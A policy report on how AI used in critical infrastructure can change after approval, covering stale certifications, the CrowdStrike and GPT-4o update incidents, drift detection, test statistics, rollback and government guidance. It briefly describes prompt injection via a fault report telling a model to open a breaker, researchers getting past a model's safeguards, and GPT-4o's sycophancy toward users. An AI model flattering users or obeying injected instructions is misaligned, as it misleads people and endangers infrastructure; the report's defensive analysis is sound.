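# Binding security requirements for AI systems deployed in critical infrastructure

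## What a binding security requirement is, and how an AI system can change after approval

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, health care and government networks. The organisations that run them have started to use artificial intelligence (AI), often as a product that an outside company hosts and keeps changing after the sale. Governments and customers try to keep such products safe through security requirements, which are rules for protecting a system against attack, misuse and failure. Some of these rules are only advice. A requirement is binding if someone can enforce it with a penalty under a law, mandatory standard, contract or condition of approval.

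Many approval procedures are designed for products that stay the same. An assessor examines the product and signs an approval, and the customer installs it. An AI system can behave differently a week later because its supplier has replaced one component, yet the original approval will still be on file.

### Who runs the infrastructure and who supplies the AI

The United States wrote its definition of critical infrastructure into law in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the statute covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Officials sort them into 16 sectors. The definition has been difficult to apply. A federal database of key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including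 petting zoos and water parks.

The "critical infrastructure" label does not by itself require an owner to secure anything. Private companies own much of the infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal work on it, relies heavily on voluntary partnerships. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended some of the arrangements behind those partnerships and told federal agencies to pass most infrastructure risk management to the states. Enforceable duties come from sector-specific rules, state law or contracts.

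In this report, the operator is the organisation that runs the infrastructure and uses the AI system, such as an electric utility. The people at control-room desks, who are usually called operators, are called staff here. The supplier is the company that provides the AI system or the model inside it. There may be a chain of suppliers, in which one company trains the model, another builds a product on it and a third rents out the computers.

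The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines operational technology as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Its examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems. Unlike an error in an office spreadsheet, which someone can correct later, a wrong command to a circuit breaker can cut power to a street.

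AI is already used on both sides of that divide. In December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies published joint guidance, *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. The guidance places predictive models, which learn from sensor data to forecast a value or flag a fault, mostly close to the machinery. Large language models, which generate text in reply to a question, typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The guidance also describes AI at the level in between, where it gives recommendations to the people supervising a whole site.

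### How a requirement comes to bind

| Route | Who enforces it | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Law or mandatory standard | A regulator, sometimes through a court | Fines, orders to correct the fault |
| Contract term | The customer | Withheld payment, termination, damages |
| Condition of approval | The body that grants the approval | Refusal, suspension or withdrawal, after which nobody may sell or use the system |

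The American power grid is the clearest example of a system governed by mandatory standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) told the US Department of Energy that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certified NERC in 2006 as the body responsible for the grid's reliability under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC writes the standards, FERC approves them, and both can enforce them. In 2005, Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, and it has since risen with inflation.

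Few other sectors have anything like this. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing based on research by former NERC security chief Tim Roxey and a group of equipment suppliers, counts only a few of the 16 sectors as regulated. It adds that sector rules typically apply to owners and operators, not to the companies that sell them equipment. This matters for AI because a utility that uses a hosted model answers to the regulator, but only the supplier can decide whether to change the model.

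A contract can close that gap because it binds the supplier directly, but normally only the parties can enforce it. A small water company also has little leverage over a large software firm, and a customer that dislikes a supplier's conduct may still need the product. A condition of approval avoids some of these problems because the approving body can refuse approval without suing anyone or proving that harm occurred. But the body has power only over what the approval covers, so it matters a great deal whether that is a company, a product or one version of a product.

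Guidance carries no penalty, so a utility breaks no rule merely by ignoring the December 2025 principles, which the agencies behind them "encourage" operators to follow. Guidance becomes mandatory when a binding text cites it. For example, the US Department of Defense wrote NIST's Special Publication 800-171 into its contracts. The publication is a catalogue of recommended controls for protecting sensitive unclassified information. It remained guidance for everyone else, but a contractor under that clause was now in breach of contract if a control was missing.

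A citation's legal effect depends on its wording. "Must comply with" creates a duty to do what the guidance recommends, whereas "must take into account" may oblige a company only to show that it read and considered the guidance. If a clause names a dated edition, the old text still applies after the standards body replaces it. If the clause refers to "the current edition", the standards body can change the parties' duties without asking them.

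A recent New York order falls between voluntary guidance and a binding requirement. In September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, ordered them to file a complete inventory of their AI uses along with their policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will judge those procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". These frameworks were voluntary, and although the order clearly requires utilities to report, it does not require them to follow every recommendation in the frameworks.

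According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year, starting within 60 days, and state the kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The reports would tell the commission much that it does not know now, since it says the extent of AI in New York's utilities "remains unclear". But they would not necessarily show that a model had been replaced. A utility could truthfully answer "generative AI" in both November and May, even if its supplier had changed the model twice in between.

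### Attestation, assessment, certification and authorisation

Whoever enforces a requirement needs evidence about whether the system meets it, and people use several words for that evidence rather loosely.

An attestation is a supplier's own signed statement that it meets a requirement. It takes little effort to produce, and it carries weight mostly because of the consequences for a supplier that signs a false one. The supplier should base it on a self-assessment, in which it goes through the requirements one by one and records which it meets. In third-party certification, an independent assessor checks whether the requirements are met and issues a formal finding. Some laws allow a supplier to certify its own product, so "certified" does not always mean that an independent assessor has examined it.

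Authorisation is a decision based on the evidence that the others provide. An official responsible for the system reads the reports, accepts the remaining risk and permits the system's use. Two officials can read the same certificate and decide differently if one plans to use the product to draft letters and the other to plan power cuts.

Some of this evidence can remain valid through any number of model updates. This includes a certificate for the data centre and a statement that the company reviews its code and restricts access to its servers, since that statement describes how the company works. Test results for the model do not carry over to an updated version, but they are the only evidence on the list about what the model will output to its users.

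### AI in use on the grid

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of California's grid, processes hundreds of requests a day to take lines and power plants out of service. In 2025 it began testing Genie, an assistant from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), to help staff check these requests. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the design from CAISO's side. Staff might ask which maintenance requests could limit a particular transmission path tomorrow. Genie searches past requests, operating procedures and public price data, gives the results and the question to a language model, and returns an answer with references. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent things. Genie also uses agents, which are programs that carry out a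 task in several steps. Its suggestions are advisory, and CAISO's staff make the final decision.

The models and agents run entirely in OATI's data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. This helps confidentiality, because CAISO's data was already stored there, but it also gives the supplier control of the running system. In July 2025, staff were testing four agents one at a time and aimed to bring the pilot into CAISO's outage software by December. Abhimanyu Thakur, an OATI vice president, said the company would keep adding agents and eventually have hundreds. Testing each agent separately is a careful way to begin, but the results apply only to the agents as they were that summer. If OATI changed the underlying language model, all of the results would be in doubt.

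Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, is buying AI from Google, a much larger organisation. Utility Dive reports that in September 2026 the utility announced it was using the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform for financial forecasting, deploying several hundred Gemini licences across its organisation, and using the WeatherNext 2 model to improve its forecasts of electricity demand. It intends to let agents carry out some multi-step processes autonomously but declined to say which. Demand forecasts feed into operations, although none of these uses amounts to running a power station. The utility's finance chief said that being short of electricity on a very cold or hot day could cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power.

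The savings are large enough that utilities will use more AI. *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments* (Larson, 2026) reports $20 million in savings from using AI to decide which plants should run. Record-keeping seems to lag behind. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it and why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey, but it fits with a regulator in New York having to ask its utilities what AI they use.

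### The parts that can change

The model is only one part of a product like Genie. The path from a question to its answer has at least six parts that someone can change, and any change that can affect the system's behaviour counts as a model update, whoever makes it.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it | Can the operator see a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which shape its answers | The model's developer or host | Only through a notice or a version number from the supplier |
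| Instructions | Standing text that the product adds to each question | The supplier; the operator may add its own | Its own text only |
| Retrieved data | Documents and records that the software looks up for each question | The operator for its own procedures; outside bodies for prices or weather | Yes for its own files, seldom for others |
| Tools and permissions | Programs the model can call, and what each can read or alter | The supplier builds the tools; the operator grants access | Yes for access, usually not for changes inside a tool |
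| Filters | Checks that block or rewrite questions and answers | Mostly the supplier | Often only when a filter blocks something |
| Serving software | The code that runs the model, sets its options and sends each question to a particular version | The host | Rarely |

Less visible parts of the system can matter as much as the weights. If a supplier tightens a filter to block questions about sabotaging electrical equipment, an engineer who asks how to take a protective relay out of service for maintenance may get a refusal, even though the weights have not changed. The host may also run the same weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can slightly alter some answers.

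The utility could sometimes notice that the model had changed, if the tone or format of its answers changed. But CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. One odd reply is therefore weak evidence of a change. A short test can also miss one. Suppose the old model gets 1% of procedural questions wrong and the new model gets 3% wrong. If the utility asks the new model 50 questions, and the errors are independent, the chance that it sees no mistakes is 0.97 to the power of 50, or about 22%.

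Performance can also decline without any change to the software. If the plant or the data changes, a model trained on older conditions becomes less accurate, which the agencies call model drift. A rule about updates will not cover this, so the remedy is continued monitoring.

### A replaced model in the control room

Suppose that control-room staff at an electric utility use a chat window to ask a language model about switching procedures and past equipment faults, and decide for themselves what to do with the answers. The supplier hosts the model in its own data centre. Before the launch, the utility approved the product after testing it and reading the supplier's certificate. It recorded the approved configuration as its baseline, the reference point for judging later changes.

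Some months later the supplier replaces the model with a newer one. The product keeps its name, and the utility receives no file or patch to approve. The utility's change control, its procedure for recording, testing and approving changes before they take effect, covers only its own computers, where nothing has changed.

The approval now rests on a stale certification, one whose evidence comes from a version or configuration that is no longer running. The new model may be safe, and may well be better than the old one, but the utility has no evidence either way. Updates to widely used software and AI products have gone badly wrong before.

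When a model only gives advice, human review lowers the risk, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* rules out generative AI for autonomous control of high-consequence systems but accepts it where a human makes the final decision. However, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely on AI can lose manual skills and miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. Staff have also learned which kinds of answers to double-check from experience with the old model, and that experience may not apply to the new one.

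There is a more serious objection, which is that a fresh approval for every update could make things worse. Some updates close security holes, and a utility that spends three months re-approving a fix is exposed for three months. A sensible rule would therefore have to separate urgent repairs from replacements of the whole model, and provide for limiting and reversing the damage when a quick change turns out badly. Four questions show how far a given law, standard or contract does this:

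1. Does it require a hardened deployment environment, in which the computers and network around the AI system let it reach and change only what its task needs?
2. Does it require rollback, meaning a return to an earlier working version or to operation without the AI system?
3. Does it require audit logs, protected records of what the system received, produced and did, in enough detail to reconstruct an incident?
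4. Does a model update trigger a new approval?

In the control-room example, the hardened environment depends least on the supplier. If the utility's network gives the chat product no route to the breakers, a new model has no route to them either. Rollback is harder, because once the supplier has retired the old model, the utility can only switch the assistant off. It then needs staff who still know how to work without it. Audit logs have to include the model's version as well as the conversation, or an investigator cannot tell whether a bad answer came before or after the replacement. A rule that defines a change as new software on the operator's own machines would not require a new approval here, since the utility installed nothing.

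## Two faulty updates and what they show about testing and rollback

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of attack. Airlines, banks and hospitals run it on their Windows machines. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad instruction can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of new detection rules, and machines that loaded it crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows devices.

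Nine months later, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The company began withdrawing the new version four days after the rollout started because the model flattered people and encouraged their bad ideas. Neither company's product was running a power station, but both companies had tested their updates and later published detailed accounts of what the tests missed.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

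CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It periodically releases a new version of the "sensor", the program on each machine, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between releases, it sends out files of detection rules, which it regards as configuration data rather than code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the choice of version applied to the sensor but not to the rule files, and the company promised customers more control over those files only after the crash. An airline could keep its sensor two versions behind and still receive new rules as soon as CrowdStrike sent them.

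The fault had been in the product since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company had added a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Nobody noticed because every test, including the 12 fixed cases in the automated tests, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble.

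One of the two new rules of 19 July checked the 21st field for a particular value. CrowdStrike's checking program passed the rule because the program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had released the rules at 04:09 UTC without a staged rollout to a few machines first. It reverted the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

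Falcon also had a certificate. CrowdStrike puts each new sensor through Microsoft's certification programme for Windows hardware and drivers, using the rule files current at the time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) rejects reports that the company bypassed this process, and that seems fair. The certificate was genuine and no one had broken a rule, but it was stale because the July file did not exist when the sensor was tested.

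### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI called the fault in GPT-4o sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the product's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old model back first and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

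OpenAI had run many checks before the launch. It scored the model on sets of stored questions, and its safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of real users tried the new version while others kept the old one. The results looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, which a flattering model is likely to earn. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

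The cause appears to have been a combination of changes OpenAI made to how the model learned from user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing parts one at a time, as California's grid operator did with its first AI agents, can miss this kind of fault.

OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle. It did not announce the update in advance and gave few details about the changes in its release notes. A business that wanted to retest the model after an update would not have known that it had changed. The product was still called GPT-4o, as it had been through five major updates in the year since its launch.

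### Central reversal and hands-on repair

OpenAI could undo its change from one place because GPT-4o ran in data centres under its control, and users had only a web page or an app. The company still had the old version and sent users' questions to that instead.

CrowdStrike also reversed its change centrally, and much faster than OpenAI did, but the faulty file was already on its customers' disks. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so a machine could crash again before it had connected to the network and fetched the good file. CrowdStrike told customers to reboot and let the machine try to download the replacement, preferably over a wired connection, which starts sooner than a wireless one. If it crashed again, someone had to delete the file by hand, which could mean starting the computer from a USB drive or finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. For cloud servers, technicians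 could repair the disk from another server or restore a copy from before 04:09. About 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The team was already probing hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to spot ransomware attacks. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patients, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Of the outages, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48. The team studied only users of one brand of health-record software. It observed them only from outside, so it could not confirm what doctors experienced or prove that Falcon caused each outage. The paper also describes the repair as always needing direct access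 to the machine, a slight overstatement, since some computers recovered on reboot.

AI in infrastructure includes both hosted systems and systems installed on site. The supplier of a hosted assistant can restore an old version within hours, but only if it has kept that version and agrees to restore it. A predictive model installed on a plant's own computers is harder to repair remotely, but the plant can keep a copy of the old model and restore it without asking anyone, as long as the machine still starts.

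### How often hosted models change

Faults as visible as these two are unusual, and a customer may never notice a smaller change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to look for such changes. A language model writes by choosing each token, a word or part of one, from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Some hosts return the logarithms of those probabilities with the answer. For more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one host) from 10 providers. They compared the average log probabilities in each set of 24 replies with those in the next 24, and flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

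The team found 37 suspected changes over a combined 42.8 years of endpoint observation, or 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed one. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, though users might expect these models to stay fixed because anyone can download their weights. The team had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they could not share details, and one of those added that it made changes regularly.

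The count may include changes with no practical effect on answers, because the method can detect a single step of extra training. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the host returns probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did. But it is much cheaper than the two methods it was compared with. At the rates for one OpenAI model, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents, against $146 and $332 for the others. A utility could use it to decide when to run a proper test.

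*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger shift, found by Kirgis and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Model names are a large part of the problem. Some are aliases, which the supplier can point at a newer model at any time. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) tracked the alias "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, and seven published safety measurements, but outsiders could not verify at any of the nine that the model answering a question was the one in the safety report. One researcher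 did the scoring, although a second checked the evidence, and the study covers only what is visible from outside. A utility might get better information by contract, but otherwise it has to rely on the supplier's claim about which version is running.

The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues found deviations from the reference weights in a third of the endpoints they audited for Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. Abraham and Bucknall give some reasons why hosts differ. Microsoft's cloud adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own service lacks, and only one of seven hosts disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Resellers may be worse. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12 as inconsistent with the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were advertised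 as one of two expensive Claude models, which suggests that some sellers were saving money. A power company is unlikely to buy from such a platform directly, but a small software firm further down its supply chain might.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also found that the same version sometimes gave a different answer when asked the same question again, at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A customer has to measure this variation before attributing a difference to an update.

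### How many tests an update needs

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of stored requests plus a set of fresh ones. Its simple first measure of drift is the share of requests whose response type, such as answering, refusing or passing the question to a human, changes between versions. If 40 of 1,000 requests move from an answer to a refusal, the drift is 4%, and an engineer can read those 40. The measure misses a wrong answer that replaces a right one, because both count as answers. To catch these errors, the utility has to mark answers as right or wrong, and it needs to mark more of them than most people would guess.

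Suppose the new version passes all n tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 3,000 tests without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Passing 50 test questions supports only the claim that it is below about 6%. Even 0.1% may be too high, since staff who ask 500 questions a day could still get a wrong answer every other day.

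The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The tests are independent. Thirty rewordings each of 100 questions count for much less than 3,000 tests.
- The questions resemble those that staff will really ask. CrowdStrike could have run a million more tests with a wildcard in the 21st field, and all of them would have passed. For the same reason the result says little about an attacker, who will look for the questions that fail.
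- Whoever marks the answers recognises a failure. OpenAI's A/B test fell short here, because it had no good measure of sycophancy.
- The version stays the same. After a model update the count goes back to zero.

Comparing two versions takes more work than checking one. If the old version fails at a rate p₁ and the new one at p₂, the number of tests for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

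The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5% for a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the test misses a real change of this size one time in five. The formula assumes independent questions and a separate sample for each version.

| Rise in failure rate | Tests needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 3% | about 770 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

Asking both versions the same questions can reduce these numbers, because only the questions that exactly one version fails show a difference between them. In the best case, where the new version fails every question the old one failed and an equal number of others, about 800 questions will reveal a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Randomness in the answers makes the real saving smaller. The utility also has to record the old version's answers before the supplier retires that version.

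Marking the answers takes the most work. If an engineer needs two minutes per answer, 2,300 answers take 77 hours, or about two working weeks. GPT-4o changed roughly every ten weeks in its first year, and at that pace one engineer would spend a fifth of the year marking. Software can mark some answers, but someone has to test that software. The customer should also read its contract before testing, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either restrict benchmarking or restrict building competing products in wording that could also cover benchmarking.

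### What rollback cannot restore

Since no affordable test will catch everything, operators need to be able to roll back, which depends first on the old version still being available. Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud listed the same model until September, 143 days later. Two utilities using that model could therefore have had different options in June, depending on where they bought it. Abraham and Bucknall found one host, Replicate, that identifies every deployment by a hash, a code computed from its contents, and keeps old versions available. This shows that suppliers could offer much more than they usually do.

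Rolling back an update also brings back any flaws it fixed. CrowdStrike's customers lost a new detection rule, which mattered less than having a working computer. If the update had fixed a vulnerability that attackers already knew about, rolling it back would have exposed customers to attack again.

The data may also have changed since the update. The utility may have rewritten its procedures in a format that suits the new model, or the product may store and reuse summaries that the new model wrote. After a rollback, the old model then works with material that nobody tested it on. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, and restoring old weights does not by itself clear stored memories.

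Rollback also does not reverse what people and machines have already done. Tuesday's rollback of GPT-4o did not undo anything users had done on its advice that weekend. If control-room staff have switched off the wrong line because of a bad answer, they must switch it back on themselves. If an AI agent has sent out 200 work orders, the utility must check them all, and without an audit log it may not be able to find every one.

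### Two models withdrawn by government order

In June 2026 customers lost access to two Anthropic models that neither they nor the company wanted to withdraw. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June barring all foreign nationals from both models. The order was based on export controls, which limit the technology foreigners may obtain. Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched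 both models off for everyone.

The reason was a report describing how Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that recalling models over such narrow findings would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic has a lot at stake in this dispute, but the government's side is hard to judge because, according to Anthropic, its letter gave no specific details of the concern.

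According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers that had already tested one of them could carry on. Those that had built everything on Fable 5 had to wait nearly three weeks or switch to something untested. This is a good argument for keeping a second, tested model, or a way of working without AI.

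The restored product also differed slightly from the original. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding work. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. An organisation that had approved Fable 5 on 10 June therefore had an outdated approval by 1 July, even though the name was the same. Its audit log would need to record which model gave each answer.

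### Fast patching and retesting

Security officials mostly want updates to arrive sooner, because attackers and defenders can now both use AI systems to find software vulnerabilities quickly. *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026) reports that Colleen Ferranti, an FBI official, told a conference in September 2026 that organisations can no longer rely on quarterly patching and should patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks. CrowdStrike similarly argues that its rule files need rapid updates because attackers change their methods from day to day.

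The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 supports slow patching less than it seems to, because the faulty rule crashed machines soon after they loaded it. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to a hundred computers and waited an hour, it would almost certainly have seen the problem, and its other customers would have lost an hour of protection. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such rules to successive groups of machines, with a waiting period after each.

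Staging is much less effective against a fault like GPT-4o's. OpenAI first tried the model on a small group, and the group liked it. A crash is obvious, but detecting a rise in wrong answers from 1% to 2% takes thousands of marked answers, however slowly the supplier rolls out the update.

It therefore makes sense to match the test to the kind of change. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a supplier should log any change to a component such as a filter or the standing instructions, update its documentation when behaviour drifts past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation when the model's abilities or refusal pattern shift substantially. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and admit that suppliers might tune their models to the test questions. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives the customer control through automatic gates that block an update until it passes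 the customer's own tests. With a hosted model, this works only if the supplier keeps the old version running in the meantime.

It is reasonable to ask for a full test before most replacements of a whole model, because a new model is usually an improvement rather than an emergency repair, and the old one can run for the few weeks the test takes. An urgent fix to the software around the model should be installed immediately, in stages, and tested afterwards. Fable 5's new classifier is harder to categorize because it was a security fix that also changed how the product handled ordinary work. An operator could accept such a fix immediately, check its most important tasks the same day and finish the full test by a fixed date, while reducing what the system may do on its own until then. Suppliers and regulators can also agree on some kinds of change in advance, as they already do for AI medical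 devices in the United States.

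## Government guidance on AI and zero trust in industrial control systems

Tests will miss some faulty updates, so an operator also has to limit the harm an AI system can do when it is wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC, with their partners, published the most detailed official advice on this for industrial sites on 3 December 2025. In April 2026, CISA and four other US government bodies added a guide to zero trust, in which every request for access is checked, wherever on the network it comes from. Private companies are not legally required to follow either document. US civilian agencies are under firmer orders about logging and patching, although they are not fined for disobeying them.

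### The four principles of December 2025

The agencies addressed the owners and operators of critical infrastructure and grouped their advice under four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Operators should learn its particular risks, train their staff, and settle with each supplier who is responsible for what.
2. **Consider AI use in the plant.** They should compare AI with other tools, protect the plant's data and find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment.
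3. **Establish governance and assurance.** They should name the people in charge, test the system and audit it regularly.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafes.** They should monitor the system and keep a way of running the plant without it.

Operators should first ask whether an established tool would do the job. The NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the partners, advises integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The agencies also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible but false answers. In the control-room example, staff could reasonably ask the assistant which procedure covers a faulty transformer, but they should not rely on it to tell them whether a line is safe to touch.

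### Network placement and data flows

Engineers often describe a plant using the Purdue model, which sorts its equipment into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and motors, and level 1 contains the controllers that drive them. Levels 2 and 3 contain the screens and servers for supervising one process or a whole site. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Most language models, including the control-room assistant, belong on these networks, even though the people reading the assistant's answers work at level 2 screens.

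The assistant needs the plant's fault records to be useful. Letting the supplier's software log in to the plant's database whenever someone asks a question is easy, but it leaves a permanent way in for an attacker who has broken into the supplier. The agencies prefer that the plant push copies of the records to a staging server, where the assistant reads them. The transfer runs one way, and the utility audits what passes through. A data diode can enforce the direction in hardware, so no software update can reverse it.

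This design protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. If a fault report contains a hidden instruction to open a breaker, the assistant may try to follow it, but it has no way to operate the breaker, so the worst it can do is give staff a bad answer. But the copies are always slightly out of date, so staff still have to take live readings from the control system.

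A one-way link does not protect data after it leaves the plant. The agencies warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety information stay valuable to attackers for years, and they advise against sharing sensitive data with externally hosted models. But the utility's assistant needs to read the switching procedures to be of much use. The utility could remove site names and network addresses from the documents before sharing them, or pay more for a model that runs on its own computers.

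### Human approval and fallback

For AI systems that only give advice, the agencies suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. If the assistant proposes an order for switching off equipment, an engineer would write it up as an ordinary switching request, and a colleague would check it against the approved procedure. This prevents a wrong answer from leading directly to a wrong action. It works only if the colleague consults something other than the assistant, and the agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors or their own senses.

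Government guidance is more cautious about AI that adjusts the controls itself, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Such a system should bring in a person when the plant reaches a safety threshold or a sensor gives a conflicting reading.

Every process that uses AI should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual work, and the operator should decide in advance what will trigger the change. For the control-room assistant, the utility might ask 100 test questions every week and switch the assistant off if it gets more than three wrong. If the errors are independent and the assistant normally gets 1% wrong, this rule would switch it off needlessly about once a year. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the rule would have about a 75% chance of detecting the problem in the first week. A rise to 2% would usually take much longer to detect.

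This fallback, unlike a rollback, does not depend on the supplier. Staff have to stay in practice, though, so a utility could switch the assistant off for one shift a month. The agencies also want each operator's incident plans to explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, so that nobody has to work this out during a blackout.

### Audit logs

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend recording an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and logging the AI under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. If the AI fetched documents through an engineer's account, the log might attribute its actions to the engineer, and an investigator could spend days investigating the wrong person. The agencies also recommend recording network traffic to and from the AI system, which would show whether plant data had been sent somewhere it should not have been.

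The guidance calls for logging "all AI system operating data", a phrase broad enough to include the model's version, but its examples are timestamps, inputs and outputs. A utility's own logging rules should therefore explicitly require a record of the model's version, the assistant's standing instructions and the documents it retrieved. If the product is hosted, the utility also needs the supplier to disclose these details.

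### Drift and retesting

To detect drift, an operator records how the system behaves when it is working well and watches for departures. For a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, for example, the agencies suggest statistical process control, a method factories have long used to spot faulty batches. If the model normally predicts 40 hours of downtime a month, with a standard deviation of 5, the operator might investigate any prediction below 25 or above 55. This would catch a sudden jump after an update but could miss a slow decline if the operator kept recalculating the normal range from recent months.

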